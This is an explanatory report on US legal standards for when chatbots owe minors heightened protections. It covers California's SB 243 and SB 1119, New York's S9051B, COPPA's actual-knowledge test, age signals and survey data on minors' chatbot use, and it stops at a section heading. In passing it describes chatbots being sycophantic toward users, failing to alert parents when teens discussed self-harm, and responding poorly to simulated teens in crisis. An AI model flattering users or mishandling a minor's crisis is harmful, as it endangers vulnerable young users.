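# When AI chatbots owe special protections to minors: legal standards, age checks and enforcement

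## What are heightened protections for minors, and why is a general chatbot a hard case?

Heightened protections for minors are duties that an online service owes to users under 18 beyond those it owes to everyone. Legislators first wrote them for websites, then for social media, and since 2025 American states have been writing them for chatbots. By the end of July 2026, 16 states had passed chatbot laws, and ten of the bills that passed had provisions specifically for minors, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by the Virginia legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS).

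A general chatbot is a conversational AI service that a company offers for many purposes and does not design for children, such as ChatGPT (OpenAI), Gemini (Google) or Claude (Anthropic). People use the same service to draft a cover letter, learn long division, find a bug in a program or talk through a breakup. Products such as Replika and Character.AI are marketed differently, and people use them to talk with an invented persona as a friend, partner or confidant. People usually call these products companion chatbots, but the term has a wider meaning in law that often includes general chatbots, and this difference causes much of the difficulty in the subject.

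### What the protections consist of

California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 13 October 2025, contains both ordinary and heightened duties. Every operator of a companion chatbot must maintain a protocol against suicide and self-harm content to protect all users. The heightened duties apply only when the operator knows that a user is a minor (AGORA, *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)*, 2025). They took effect with the law's other core requirements on 1 January 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*.

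Across laws and companies' own policies, the protections fall into five main kinds:

- Content limits keep certain material away from minors. SB 243 requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for a known minor. Newer laws also restrict the chatbot's manner: New York's S9051B, signed on 28 October 2026 and in force from 1 January 2027, bars flattery of minors.
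- Reminders interrupt long conversations. Under SB 243 a known minor must receive a notice at least every three hours, with the advice to take a break and the information that the chatbot is not human.
- Parental controls give an adult some say over a minor's account. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* describes a page from which parents can remove voice mode and image generation, or set quiet hours during which ChatGPT will not work.
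- Limits on memory and time restrict how much a chatbot carries over from earlier conversations and how long a minor can use it. California's SB 1119, signed on 10 September 2026, will require operators to switch memory off by default and to cap a minor's use at one hour per session and two hours per day, from 1 July 2027.
- Data restrictions govern what the company does with a minor's words. SB 1119 prohibits the sale of personal information that a chatbot gathers from a child.

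Whether a protection for minors counts as heightened depends on what the law already requires for adults. For example, JCOTS recommends a break reminder every two hours for all users, so in a state that adopted the recommendation, that reminder would be an ordinary duty rather than a heightened protection for minors.

Whether a safety feature is on by default can matter more than the feature itself. Engadget's *How to set up ChatGPT's parental controls to protect your teen* explains that ChatGPT's quiet hours are off until a parent turns them on. California's time limits will be on by default. According to the text of SB 1119 that CalMatters (2026) publishes, only a parent can change them, and they stay fixed if no parent has linked an account. The two arrangements differ little for families with attentive parents, but a teenager whose parents never open the settings will have no quiet hours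 on ChatGPT and will be subject to the full California limit.

A protection also has to work in practice. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, with stricter safeguards for users aged 13 to 17. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, from the advocacy group Common Sense Media, reports on more than 4,000 test prompts from before and after the launch. ChatGPT reliably refused explicit sexual roleplay. But when testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts with a linked parent, the parent accounts received no alerts. Common Sense Media campaigns for stricter chatbot laws, and its overall rating of "unacceptable risk" involves judgement, but whether an alert arrived is a matter of fact.

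### The service and the user

Each of these protections depends on a service-level decision about whether the chatbot as a whole owes minors heightened protections and a user-level decision about whether the current user should receive them.

SB 243 makes the service-level decision in advance by defining which products are companion chatbots. The user-level decision depends on what the operator knows about each person. OpenAI also makes a user-level decision when it places people in ChatGPT for Teens. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, the company does this automatically if a user states an age between 13 and 17 or if its system estimates that the user is under 18.

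Whether minors use a service and whether its operator knows that a particular user is a minor are separate questions. A tax-advice chatbot with almost no young users may owe minors nothing special as a service, yet its operator may know that one user is twelve because the user has said so. With general chatbots, it is more often the case that minors almost certainly use the service but it is very uncertain which users they are.

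If a regulator wrongly decides that a service owes minors no special protections, every minor on it goes without them, and better age checks won't help. A mistaken age check affects one user at a time, either by treating a minor as an adult (a missed minor) or an adult as a minor (a misclassified adult). Tightening a check to catch more minors will usually restrict more adults by mistake, so somebody has to decide how many misclassified adults to accept in order to miss fewer minors.

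### Thirteen, sixteen and eighteen

Most laws for minors draw a line at one of three birthdays.

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a US federal statute of 1998, covers children under 13. A service that is aimed at them, or that knows a user is under 13, needs a parent's consent before it collects the child's personal data. Companies use the same age cutoff in their own rules. ChatGPT for Teens starts at 13, and Google lets younger children use Gemini only through Family Link, its system of parent-managed accounts, where parents can switch off access at any time.

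Lawmakers tend to relax parental control and lift the strictest bans at 16. SB 1119 requires that parents be able to block a child under 16 from a companion chatbot entirely, but it does not require this option for 16- and 17-year-olds. California also prohibited addictive social media features for under-16s in September 2026 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The heightened protections end at 18, and the California and New York chatbot laws both protect everyone below that age.

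It is doubtful that these age cutoffs track risk well. JCOTS found little firm support for age thresholds in research on child development, and cites a warning from the American Psychological Association that age is an unreliable marker of maturity. Still, there is some evidence for treating younger teenagers differently. In a national survey by Common Sense Media, 13- and 14-year-olds were more likely than older teenagers to trust what a chatbot told them. Age is a crude measure of vulnerability, but an operator can at least try to check it, unlike temperament or loneliness.

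### Four triggers, five kinds of check

Laws disagree about what should set the duty off. There are four main approaches:

- Under an actual-knowledge standard, the duty begins when the provider knows that a particular user is a minor. Some laws add constructive knowledge, which means they treat a provider as knowing what it should have known.
- Under an audience-composition standard, the duty depends on whether the service is aimed at minors or on how large a share of its users they are.
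- Under a likely-access standard, the duty begins when minors are likely to use the service, whether or not anyone meant it for them.
- Under the newest laws, of which SB 1119 is one, the provider must either establish users' ages or give the protections to everybody.

The actual knowledge test applies to individual users, while the audience composition and likely access tests apply to a service as a whole. A provider that meets either of the service-level tests must still work out which of its users are minors or extend the protections to everyone. The newest laws make that choice explicit.

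Age assurance is any method of establishing a user's age or age range. With self-declaration, the user states an age or birth date and nobody checks it. Age inference predicts age from behaviour, account data or the conversation itself. Facial age estimation predicts it from an image of the user's face. Age verification relies on an identity document or another authoritative record. An age signal is an age range that a device, operating system or app store passes to the service. California's AB 1043, signed in 2025, will create these signals in four bands: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, and 18 or over. EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup* notes that the law does not require anyone to upload an identity document.

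### Why general chatbots are a poor fit

A game for eight-year-olds and a sports-betting site are easy cases because each is meant for a particular age group, but a general chatbot is not. A nurse, a novelist and a fourteen-year-old writing a history essay may all use the same chatbot, and any of them might ask the same question about drug doses. Separate products for different ages would solve this, but users would first have to be sorted by age.

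Many general chatbots also answer visitors who have no account, but most of the protections above assume one. To enforce a two-hour daily limit, the operator must recognise returning users, and parental controls must be linked to a particular person. JCOTS proposes letting anyone use a restricted version and requiring a login for intimate features. That suits anonymous use fairly well, but the operator must still work out how old the account holder is.

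People also confide in chatbots. JCOTS cites a national survey by researchers at RAND and Harvard in which 13.1% of American youth, about 5.4 million people, had used generative AI for mental health advice. In a six-month qualitative study that JCOTS also describes, participants often began with a practical task and drifted into something more intimate, and some became emotionally dependent. So a user's purpose at the start of a conversation is a poor guide to the risk later in it. Because users confide in chatbots, operators also get evidence about age that a search engine or a news site rarely has, such as a complaint about a teacher.

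Finally, providers have generally not aimed these products at children, which makes it hard to apply any standard based on the intended audience. This is less true now, because a company that advertises ChatGPT for Teens cannot easily claim that it has no teenagers in mind, and Google's arrangement for under-13s invites families to use its product, though with careful controls.

### Whether ChatGPT is a "companion chatbot"

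Many of the new laws apply to companion chatbots, so whether they cover general chatbots depends on how they define a companion chatbot. The JCOTS glossary defines it by purpose, as a chatbot that a company designs and markets to offer emotional support or social interaction. California's SB 243 instead defines it by capability, as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship across several interactions. SB 1119 adopts the same definition.

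*Companion chatbots*, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of SB 1119 dated 1 July 2026, concludes that ChatGPT and Gemini can meet this test because of how they behave. Many general chatbots speak in the first person, use emotional language, recall earlier chats and can be highly sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing too readily.

Providers might argue that SB 243 does not cover their general chatbots, because it excludes a bot "used only for" customer service, productivity and analysis, or certain other business tasks. JCOTS reports that analysts worry these exclusions could exempt mainstream chatbots. The word "only" makes the argument difficult for a product that people also use for company, and the history of SB 1119 makes it harder still. Legislators named that act Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide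 after long conversations with ChatGPT. Reading the definition to leave out ChatGPT would exclude the case that gave the law its name. A committee's analysis does not bind a court, but the evidence of what the legislature intended is strong.

New York's wording more clearly covers general chatbots. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the text of S9051B, covers any generative AI system with a natural language interface that "provides ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". That phrase doesn't mention friendship or social needs. The bill exempts chatbots for customer service and for research or technical assistance, but only if they cannot respond on other topics, as a general chatbot is meant to do. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reported that business groups objected to the bill's scope. The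 breadth also makes the rules harder to apply. A rule against flattery, for example, is easier to apply to an artificial girlfriend than to a tutor who praises a good paragraph. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, whom Levy quotes, asked "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins."

Virginia legislators considered both approaches in 2026. A House bill, HB 635, covered chatbots that simulate a sustained human-like relationship, while a Senate bill, SB 796, used language broad enough to cover general chatbots. Neither became law that session, and the legislature sent both to JCOTS for study. In its August 2026 report, the commission favored the broader approach, finding that separating "AI companions" from other chatbots that people use for companionship is "not meaningful from a policy standpoint". It attributed the risks to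 the underlying language models and to design features such as sycophancy, which products in both groups share. Usage data also support the broader approach. The UK's AI Security Institute found that only 5% of people who turned to AI for emotional support used chatbots marketed for companionship.

JCOTS also reports the best evidence against treating companion chatbots and general assistants alike. Researchers simulated adolescents in crisis on 25 popular chatbots, 15 of them companions and 10 general assistants. The general assistants responded appropriately more than 80% of the time, and the companions 22.2% of the time. This gap is a reason to demand more of companion products or inspect them first, but it is a weak reason to exempt general assistants, because a product that fails less often can still do more total harm if far more teenagers use it.

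## When does a provider actually know that a user is a minor?

If SB 243 covers ChatGPT, OpenAI's duties to a fifteen-year-old user still depend on whether it knows that the user is a minor. Congress used the same condition in COPPA, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces COPPA, has been interpreting it for more than two decades. Laws that apply this test to chatbots share its main weakness, which is that a company can benefit from not finding out how old its users are.

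### What COPPA requires, and of whom

Under COPPA's current regulations, in eCFR's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule (COPPA Rule)*, an operator must not only get a parent's consent but also notify the parent, let the parent review the child's information and refuse further use of it, keep the information secure, and not make a game or prize conditional on data the activity doesn't need. COPPA does not control what a child reads or hears, and in their published answers to common questions, FTC staff advise parents who worry about unsuitable material to look into filtering software.

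A service "directed to children" owes these duties even if its operator doesn't know that a particular visitor is a child, while a service for a general audience owes them only if its operator has actual knowledge that it is collecting or keeping personal information from a child. The law also covers operators of advertising networks and plug-ins when they know they are collecting data from users of someone else's children's site. It does not cover most nonprofit organisations.

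For a general chatbot, whether the operator needs a parent's consent depends almost entirely on the knowledge test, because the other conditions are easy to meet. Personal information includes a name, an IP address, a customer number in a cookie and a recording of a child's voice. It also includes anything a child tells the operator about herself or her parents, once the operator combines it with such an identifier. A ten-year-old who logs in and writes about her parents' divorce has therefore given the operator personal information, even though nobody asked for it. If the operator knows she is ten, it needs a parent's consent to collect that information.

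### How an operator comes to know

The regulations do not define actual knowledge, so companies rely on the FTC's guidance. The FTC says an operator has actual knowledge if its service asks for and receives information that allows it to work out the person's age, such as a birth date on a registration page. The agency also counts answers to "age identifying" questions, such as "What grade are you in?"

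COPPA does not require the operator of a general-audience service to ask users their age. An operator that does ask may rely on the answers, even false ones, if it asks in a neutral way. According to FTC staff, a form that lets users freely enter a month and year of birth is neutral. A menu that offers only birth years of people aged 13 or over is not, and neither is a box to tick beside "I am over 12 years old". The operator may rely on an answer only until it learns that the user is under 13. If a parent writes in to report a child's age or school grade, the operator has actual knowledge from then on, whatever the child entered at registration. It must then obtain parental consent or delete the child's information. It may also block the child, since COPPA allows a general-audience service to exclude under-13s.

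FTC staff also discuss a case closer to a chatbot, in which a child states her age in an online forum whose operator never asks for it. The operator may not have actual knowledge if nobody who works there is aware of the post. It may have actual knowledge if it monitors posts, if a responsible employee sees this one, or if someone alerts the operator to it. A post about attending elementary school can also show that she is a child, even if she doesn't give her age.

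It is unclear how this applies to chatbots. A child on a forum writes to other users, and the operator may not be monitoring the posts, whereas a child using a chatbot writes to the operator's own product, which processes every word in order to reply. A company could argue that no employee read the message. But SB 243 requires operators to respond when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, and they cannot do that at scale without scanning conversations by machine, which looks much like monitoring. The FTC's example about school grades is an even bigger problem for the companies. A chatbot may well ask a user who wants help with fractions what grade she is in. If she types "fifth", the service has asked for and received information that reveals her age. A court might decide that the operator did not ask a question its software generated, but it is hard to see why, since the same question on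 a sign-up page would count as the operator's.

An operator can also have an estimate of a user's age, as OpenAI does when its system predicts that someone is under 18. A company that thinks a user is 60% likely to be a minor does not know that she is one, though at 99% the distinction between estimating and knowing begins to look like a technicality. The guidance sets no probability threshold, and the looser standards of knowledge exist partly to deal with such cases.

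### From knowledge to suspicion

Legislators and campaigners who find actual knowledge too narrow have proposed or adopted several looser standards that let a regulator win a case with less evidence.

| Standard | Example of the wording | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | "actual knowledge that it is collecting or maintaining personal information from a child" | In force in the COPPA regulations |
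| Wilful disregard | a business that "willfully disregards the consumer's age" | In force in California's consumer privacy law |
| Reason to believe | "reason to know" | The FTC rejected it for COPPA in 2013 |
| Should have known | "should be reasonably expected to have" knowledge | Proposed to the FTC, which declined in January 2024 |
| Implied by circumstances | "knowingly", which covers implied and constructive knowledge | In early drafts of COPPA; Congress replaced it in 1998 |

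The FTC treats wilful disregard as a form of actual knowledge. In *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2024), its proposal to amend the regulations, the agency cited the Supreme Court's 2011 decision in *Global-Tech v. SEB*, which said that people who "know enough to blind themselves to direct proof of critical facts" in effect know those facts. If a safety reviewer at a chatbot company read the message "mom says I can have my own phone when I turn 12" and closed the file without a note, the company could hardly claim that it didn't know the user was a child.

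California reaches a similar result by statute. Its consumer privacy law restricts the sale and sharing of data about consumers under 16, and a clause quoted by the California Senate Judiciary Committee treats a business that wilfully disregards a consumer's age as having known it. The FTC's version is a little narrower because it applies when an operator disregards the fact that "a particular user is a child", so there must be some fact about that user to disregard. California's phrase, "the consumer's age", might more easily cover a company that arranges its business to avoid learning anyone's age.

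A "reason to believe" standard is met when facts the company already has point to a minor, even if nobody deliberately ignored them. An example is a user who wants help with fractions every weekday at four and complains about recess. A "should have known" standard also counts facts the company would have found if it had taken ordinary care. Where the law implies knowledge from objective circumstances, the outcome depends almost entirely on what a reasonable operator would have concluded, rather than on the company's state of mind. In practice these standards overlap, and lawyers group them as constructive knowledge.

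Only Congress can change COPPA's actual-knowledge standard for general-audience services. Early drafts of the law applied to operators that "knowingly" collected children's data. Under federal case law, that word covers actual, implied and constructive knowledge, and after hearing witnesses Congress replaced it with "actual knowledge". The FTC reads the change as a deliberate rejection of the broader standard, and it declined to loosen the test for general-audience services when it amended the regulations in 2013.

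When the Federal Trade Commission reviewed its children's privacy rules again, the technology company SuperAwesome asked it to cover operators that ought to know they are dealing with children. The 5Rights Foundation, which campaigns for children's privacy, wanted evidence about the audiences of a service and its competitors to count too. The agency declined both requests in January 2024. Its final amendments, which took effect on 23 June 2025, kept the actual-knowledge test.

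### "Knows" and "actual knowledge" in California

SB 243 is in force, and its duties to minors apply to "a user that the operator knows is a minor". The enacted text does not define "knows" or use the terms "actual" or "constructive". Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. If a child never stated an age, the plaintiff will want a broader reading of "knows" than the operator will.

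In January 2026 Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 243, amended another of his bills, SB 300, to settle the wording. Under the new text the duties would apply "when an operator has actual knowledge that a user is a minor". People who described the bill could not agree on what this would do:

- The Senate Judiciary Committee wrote that it "expands the protections in SB 243" by changing the threshold to actual knowledge.
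- The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that it merely "clarifies" when the duties apply.
- The official digest, which CalMatters' *SB 300* (2026) reproduces along with the text, has operators acting on "constructive knowledge".
- The California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics supported the bill because, in its view, a constructive-knowledge standard would stop companies from avoiding responsibility "simply because they lack direct confirmation of a user's age".

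The digest and the paediatricians misdescribed SB 300. The bill wrote in an actual-knowledge standard, which constructive knowledge is meant to loosen, so it could not have introduced constructive knowledge. The opponents' letter is good evidence of this. TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association objected that the bill would make operators "prevent" sexually explicit material, where SB 243 requires only reasonable measures, and that it would cover more than images. They did not object to the knowledge wording, as they surely would have if the bill had introduced a constructive-knowledge standard with a private right to sue attached.

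If anything, SB 300 would have narrowed the law on this point by removing the argument that "knows" includes what a company ought to know. The Senate passed it 38–0 on 26 January 2026 and two Assembly committees approved it, but on 30 August the Assembly moved it to the inactive file without a final vote. It had gone no further by 4 December, and because the two-year session is over, a legislator would have to reintroduce it. SB 243 therefore still leaves "knows" undefined, and courts will have to interpret it.

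### Knowledge by signal

The Senate committee may have had a better reason for seeing an expansion than appears in its analysis. It listed AB 1043, which will create California's age signals from 2027, among the existing laws relevant to SB 300. AB 1043 changes what companies know about users' ages without changing the standard of knowledge.

When someone sets up a device, the operating system will ask the account holder for the user's age or birth date. A developer must request the resulting age signal when a user downloads and launches its application, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Once the developer receives the signal, the law treats it as having actual knowledge of the user's age range. This applies on every platform where the application is available, even if the developer wilfully ignores the signal, as the Senate Judiciary Committee notes.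 A teenager whose phone has reported that she is between 13 and 15 should therefore remain a known minor when she opens the same chatbot on a laptop, at least if she logs in.

AB 1043 gives developers knowledge of users' ages but attaches few duties to it. Kelley Drye's *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety*, a law firm's guide, notes that the act does not specify how a developer should respond to what it learns. The duties come from other laws, and the California Legislature's analysis of the bill cites the state's consumer privacy law as an example. That law limits selling or sharing children's data only when a business actually knows the person's age, and an age signal could supply that knowledge.

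The same reasoning should extend to SB 243. If a developer by law has actual knowledge that a user's age range is below 18, it is difficult to argue that the developer does not "know" the user is a minor, since actual knowledge satisfies any reading of "knows". SB 300 would have made this link explicit by using the same phrase in both laws. Without it, the link is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

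A signal may matter under federal law too. A state cannot decide what counts as knowledge under COPPA, but a company that receives a signal that a user is under 13 is in much the same position as one that receives a letter from a parent. Unlike with other age checks, a developer can receive the signal without first getting a parent's consent. The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) explains that information about a visitor's age does not count as personal information collected from a child if it comes from another source, such as a reliable third-party platform.

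Legislators are still adjusting the scheme. On 27 August 2026 they passed AB 1856, which would exempt qualifying distributors of open-source software from the duties of operating system providers if the governor signs it (CyberInsider, 2026). The exemption matters to developers of Linux, a free operating system, but has little bearing on the makers of ChatGPT.

### The cost of asking

A company can be liable if it asks users for their ages and then neither screens out children under 13 nor gets their parents' consent. FTC staff cite the cases against Yelp, Path, Playdom and Sony BMG as examples. In such cases, the company's own records contain the ages the children gave, so the regulator does not need to show what an employee thought or what an algorithm inferred.

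The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation, and each child may count as a separate violation. The FTC has sought no civil penalty in some COPPA cases and obtained millions of dollars in others. The amount depends on factors such as how many children were involved, what the company did with their data, its size and its record. A company that had never asked for a birth date would have been much harder to pursue.

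The central objection to the actual-knowledge standard is that it gives companies a reason not to find out that they are serving children, and people on several sides accept it. The FTC has said that a platform may have an incentive to avoid learning that uploaded material is aimed at children. In comments to the agency, the 5Rights Foundation called the incentive "perverse", and a group of state attorneys general argued that platforms gain from ignorance because it lets them collect advertising data from everybody. SB 243 drew the same complaint from the start. *California's next AI chatbots fight* (Axios, 2025) reports that some child safety groups thought it weaker than a rival bill that Newsom vetoed, because actual knowledge is hard to obtain and a company can therefore easily claim to have none.

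The case for requiring actual knowledge is stronger than it may seem. If a company is liable for what it ought to have known, its safest course is to check every user's age, which means collecting more data from adults and children alike. Industry groups made this argument to the FTC. The Family Online Safety Institute, a nonprofit, predicted that general-audience services would treat every user as a child, switch off features that suit teenagers, or add more age gates, which it considers ineffective. Engine, which speaks for start-ups, argued that a bright-line test costs small companies less than a vague one. These groups had an interest in the outcome, and their predictions are not evidence. But their reasoning applies to any law that penalizes companies for failing to investigate, and for a chatbot provider, investigating would mean searching private conversations for signs that a user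 is a minor.

COPPA also made it difficult to check a visitor's age, even for a company that wanted to. To estimate age from a photograph, a company must collect the photograph, and a child's photograph is personal information that requires a parent's consent. The company may therefore need consent before it can find out whether the visitor is a child. A commenter asked the FTC for an exception, and in April 2025 the agency replied that it had not proposed one. It also declined to require services with a mixed audience to go beyond the ages that users declare, because it lacked evidence on the benefits and burdens.

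Ten months later the FTC eased its position. In a policy statement of 25 February 2026, it promised not to take enforcement action against general-audience and mixed-audience services that collect personal information solely to verify age, even without consent (Cooley, *FTC Issues COPPA Enforcement Discretion Policy to Incentivize Use of Age Verification*, 2026). The conditions include proper deletion of the data, clear notice to parents and children, and a method that determines age accurately (White, *FTC policy statement signals COPPA enforcement flexibility around age verification practices*). The policy statement does not change the regulations, but the FTC plans to review them.

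The statement protects companies from liability for asking a user's age, but not from the liability that comes with knowing it. Laura Riposo VanDruff, a former FTC official whom White interviewed, said that this "puts companies in a bind". If a company checks ages, as the agency wants, every gap in its handling of children's data becomes a knowing violation. Knowing a user's age can also trigger what VanDruff called a "cascade" of duties under state laws. For a chatbot in California, the first of these laws is SB 243, which provides for $1,000 per violation.

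### How much of the gap the newer rules close

Defenders of the knowledge standard can answer that providers now benefit less from not knowing a user's age. Wilful disregard counts as knowledge, and from 2027 California developers will not be able to avoid learning users' ages, because operating systems will supply them. Both points have some merit, and the one about operating systems is stronger.

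A wilful-disregard rule covers companies that had evidence a user was a minor and ignored it. It should work better against chatbots than against most websites, because users tell chatbots so much. A regulator with access to the logs could find the conversations in which a child mentioned her age and ask why the company did nothing. But somebody has to obtain the logs, and a parent who sues will usually have only one child's account to go on. The rule is also of little use when the user gives no sign of being a minor. If a sixteen-year-old asks a chatbot for coding help in competent adult prose, the company has no evidence to disregard. At least on the FTC's reading, choosing not to ask for ages is not wilful disregard, since the agency also maintains that general-audience services have no duty to investigate.

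Age signals address the incentive to avoid learning users' ages. Developers of applications within the scheme must request the signal, so they can no longer lawfully choose not to ask. The signal gives them an age range without requiring them to collect documents or photographs. This improves on COPPA, under which protecting users' privacy meant not knowing their ages.

One remaining practical gap is that the signal repeats whatever the account holder entered when setting up the device. Kelley Drye contrasts this with Utah's App Store Accountability Act, which requires app stores to verify ages by commercially available methods. A parent setting up a child's first phone may well enter the right birth date, but a teenager's hand-me-down phone will still signal the previous owner's age. Shared devices are another gap. A coalition of consumer groups told the FTC that children often watch videos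 while logged in to a parent's account, and that a rule relying on the account would mislabel large numbers of them as adults. The coalition was writing about online video, but chatbots on shared devices raise the same difficulty.

The duty to request a signal also arises when a user downloads and launches an application. Someone who opens a chatbot in a web browser without an account has done neither, and the operator may have no earlier signal to link to the visit. For these users, a knowledge standard changes little from COPPA.

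Rules based on signals or wilful disregard also give no weight to a company's general knowledge that many of its users are minors. Under COPPA, a chatbot provider could commission a survey, learn that it has a million users under 13, and still lack actual knowledge about any of them. FTC staff take a similar view of companies that make social media plug-ins. If a parents' organisation sends one of them a list of children's sites that use its plug-in, the list alone is unlikely to amount to actual knowledge, and the company has no duty to investigate. Legislators who want general knowledge to count have to attach the duty to the service, whether or not anyone can identify the minors who use it.

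## How many minors use general chatbots, and does their share decide the matter?

A law can impose the duty on a service based on its audience. A regulator who can show that a service is aimed at minors, or that enough minors use it, doesn't have to prove what the operator knew about any one child. The regulator still needs a count of the minors and a rule about how many is enough. Researchers have produced much better figures since 2025, but most of them measure the share of minors who use chatbots, while an audience test usually depends on the share of chatbot users who are minors.

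### What surveys and tracking software have found

The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, has the most detailed figures on US teenagers. *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025) reports on an online survey of 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17, conducted between 25 September and 9 October 2025. The polling company Ipsos recruited them through their parents. In the survey, 64% said they ever used an AI chatbot "like ChatGPT, Copilot or Character.ai". Use rose with age, from 57% of those aged 13 and 14 to 68% of those aged 15 to 17. About three in ten teenagers used a chatbot every day, including 16% who did so several times a day or almost constantly. JCOTS gives the daily figure as 28% but describes it as "almost daily", whereas the survey category was daily use.

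Most of this use is practical. In the same survey wave, more than half of teenagers had used chatbots to find information or do schoolwork, compared with 16% for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice, according to Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026).

Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) also covers younger children. It draws on a March 2026 survey of 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17, whom the research company SSRS invited through parents on its standing panel (SSRS, *The Common Sense Media Census*, 2026). Two-thirds (67%) said they had used a chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, at least once. The share was 58% among those aged 9 to 12, 71% among those aged 13 to 15 and 77% among those aged 16 and 17. When the children named the AI tool they used most, 40% named ChatGPT and 1% named Claude.

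A later survey from the same organisation gave a lower figure for the youngest group. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), published on 27 October, reports on 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17. Nearly half of those aged 9 to 12 had used a chatbot or companion, including 36% of 9-year-olds and 55% of 11-year-olds. By 13 the figure was 73%. The later survey appears to have focused on free time, while the March question had no such limit. In the March survey, 47% of the 9- to 12-year-olds who used AI did so on a school device, so school use may explain much of the difference.

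All these figures depend on what children say about themselves, and a child whose parent signed them up for the survey may not report everything. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, avoids this problem by installing tracking software. Its *Children's Passive Online Measurement* (2026) recorded the websites and apps that 701 children aged 8 to 14 visited over a 28-day period between October 2025 and March 2026. In that time, 33% of the children visited ChatGPT: 16% of those aged 8 and 9, 35% of those aged 10 to 12 and 48% of those aged 13 and 14. Ofcom also published figures from a separate Ipsos panel, on which 60% of 15- to 17-year-olds visited ChatGPT in November 2025.

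| Product | US, 13–17, ever use (Faverio and Sidoti) | UK, 8–14, visited in 28 days (Ofcom) | UK, 15–17, visited in November 2025 (Ofcom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 59% | 33% | 60% |
| Gemini | 23% | 5% | 11% |
| Meta AI | 20% | not measured | not measured |
| Copilot | 14% | 6% | 6% |
| Character.AI | 9% | 2% | 2% |
| Claude | 3% | not in the top ten | not in the top ten |

The tracking data have faults too. Ofcom counts any visit longer than a second, so a child who opens ChatGPT by accident counts as a visitor. Among ChatGPT's visitors aged 8 to 14, the quarter who used it least spent less than a minute on it in the month, while the quarter who used it most averaged 3 hours 54 minutes. The data also miss some use, because the software cannot track Chromebooks, school computers or AI built into other products, such as the summaries in Google Search. The figures for smaller products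 rest on very few children, since 2% of 701 is about 14.

These faults are too small to change the main finding. Surveys and tracking data from both sides of the Atlantic show that about half or more of teenagers use ChatGPT, as do a substantial minority of children below its minimum age. Its operator can certainly foresee that minors use it. The evidence is much thinner for Claude, which is why regulators should assess each product separately rather than chatbots as a whole.

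### Why a popular product can have a small share of minors

Suppose a country has M minors, of whom a fraction m use a chatbot, and A adults, of whom a fraction a use it. The share of users who are minors is then:

(M × m) ÷ (M × m + A × a)

The surveys measure the proportion of minors who use chatbots. Minors' share of all users depends just as much on how many adults there are and how many of them use the product. JCOTS cites a 2026 Pew survey in which about 50% of American adults used chatbots, compared with 64% of teenagers a few months earlier. The United States has roughly 21 million people aged 13 to 17 and 267 million adults. That gives about 13 million teenage users and 134 million adult users, so teenagers make up around 9% of the total.

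The British figures allow a similar estimate for ChatGPT alone. Ofcom reports that 31% of online adults visited it in November 2025, or about 15.5 million of some 50 million. Britain has about 5.7 million children aged 8 to 14 and 2.5 million aged 15 to 17, of whom about 3.4 million would have visited in a month. Minors would then be around 18% of ChatGPT's audience, and children under 13 around 6%, even though most older teenagers use it. This rough estimate combines two measurement systems, but with an error of a few points in either, adults would still be a large majority of the audience.

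Survey questions about "AI" in general can hide this difference between products. Ofcom's *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026) reports that 56% of children aged 8 to 17 use AI, and its *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026) reports that 54% of adults use AI tools. These figures suggest that minors and adults use AI about equally, but the tracked rate of ChatGPT use among 15- to 17-year-olds was nearly double the adult rate.

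### What the companies publish and what they allow

OpenAI discloses its total number of users. In April 2026 its staff told a meeting of European online safety centres that ChatGPT had around 900 million weekly users, according to the notes in Better Internet for Kids' *Meeting with OpenAI* (2026), which include no figure for minors. By the middle of the year the total was close to a billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026).

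NDTV's *OpenAI delays ChatGPT adult mode amid concerns over suicide cases* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI internally estimated that roughly 100 million users under 18 interact with ChatGPT each week, or about 11% of 900 million users. The reported figure comes with no explanation of the method and no breakdown by age, so it doesn't show how many of these users are young enough for COPPA to cover. Comparable estimates for Gemini and Claude do not appear to be public. OpenAI's main study of how people use ChatGPT, from September 2025, excluded users who had given an age under 18.

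The companies' terms of use are a poor guide to who actually uses their chatbots. The Youth AI Safety Institute notes that the most popular chatbots, including ChatGPT, set a minimum age of 13, though Google's Family Link accounts are an exception. At the time of Faverio and Sidoti's survey, Anthropic's terms required users of Claude to be 18, but 3% of teenagers said they used it anyway. A higher minimum age probably reduces the number of minors, but Claude is also less well known than ChatGPT, and the survey cannot separate the two effects. A minimum of 13 does not keep out younger children, since 35% of British 10- to 12-year-olds visited ChatGPT within a month.

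### When COPPA treats a service as "directed to children"

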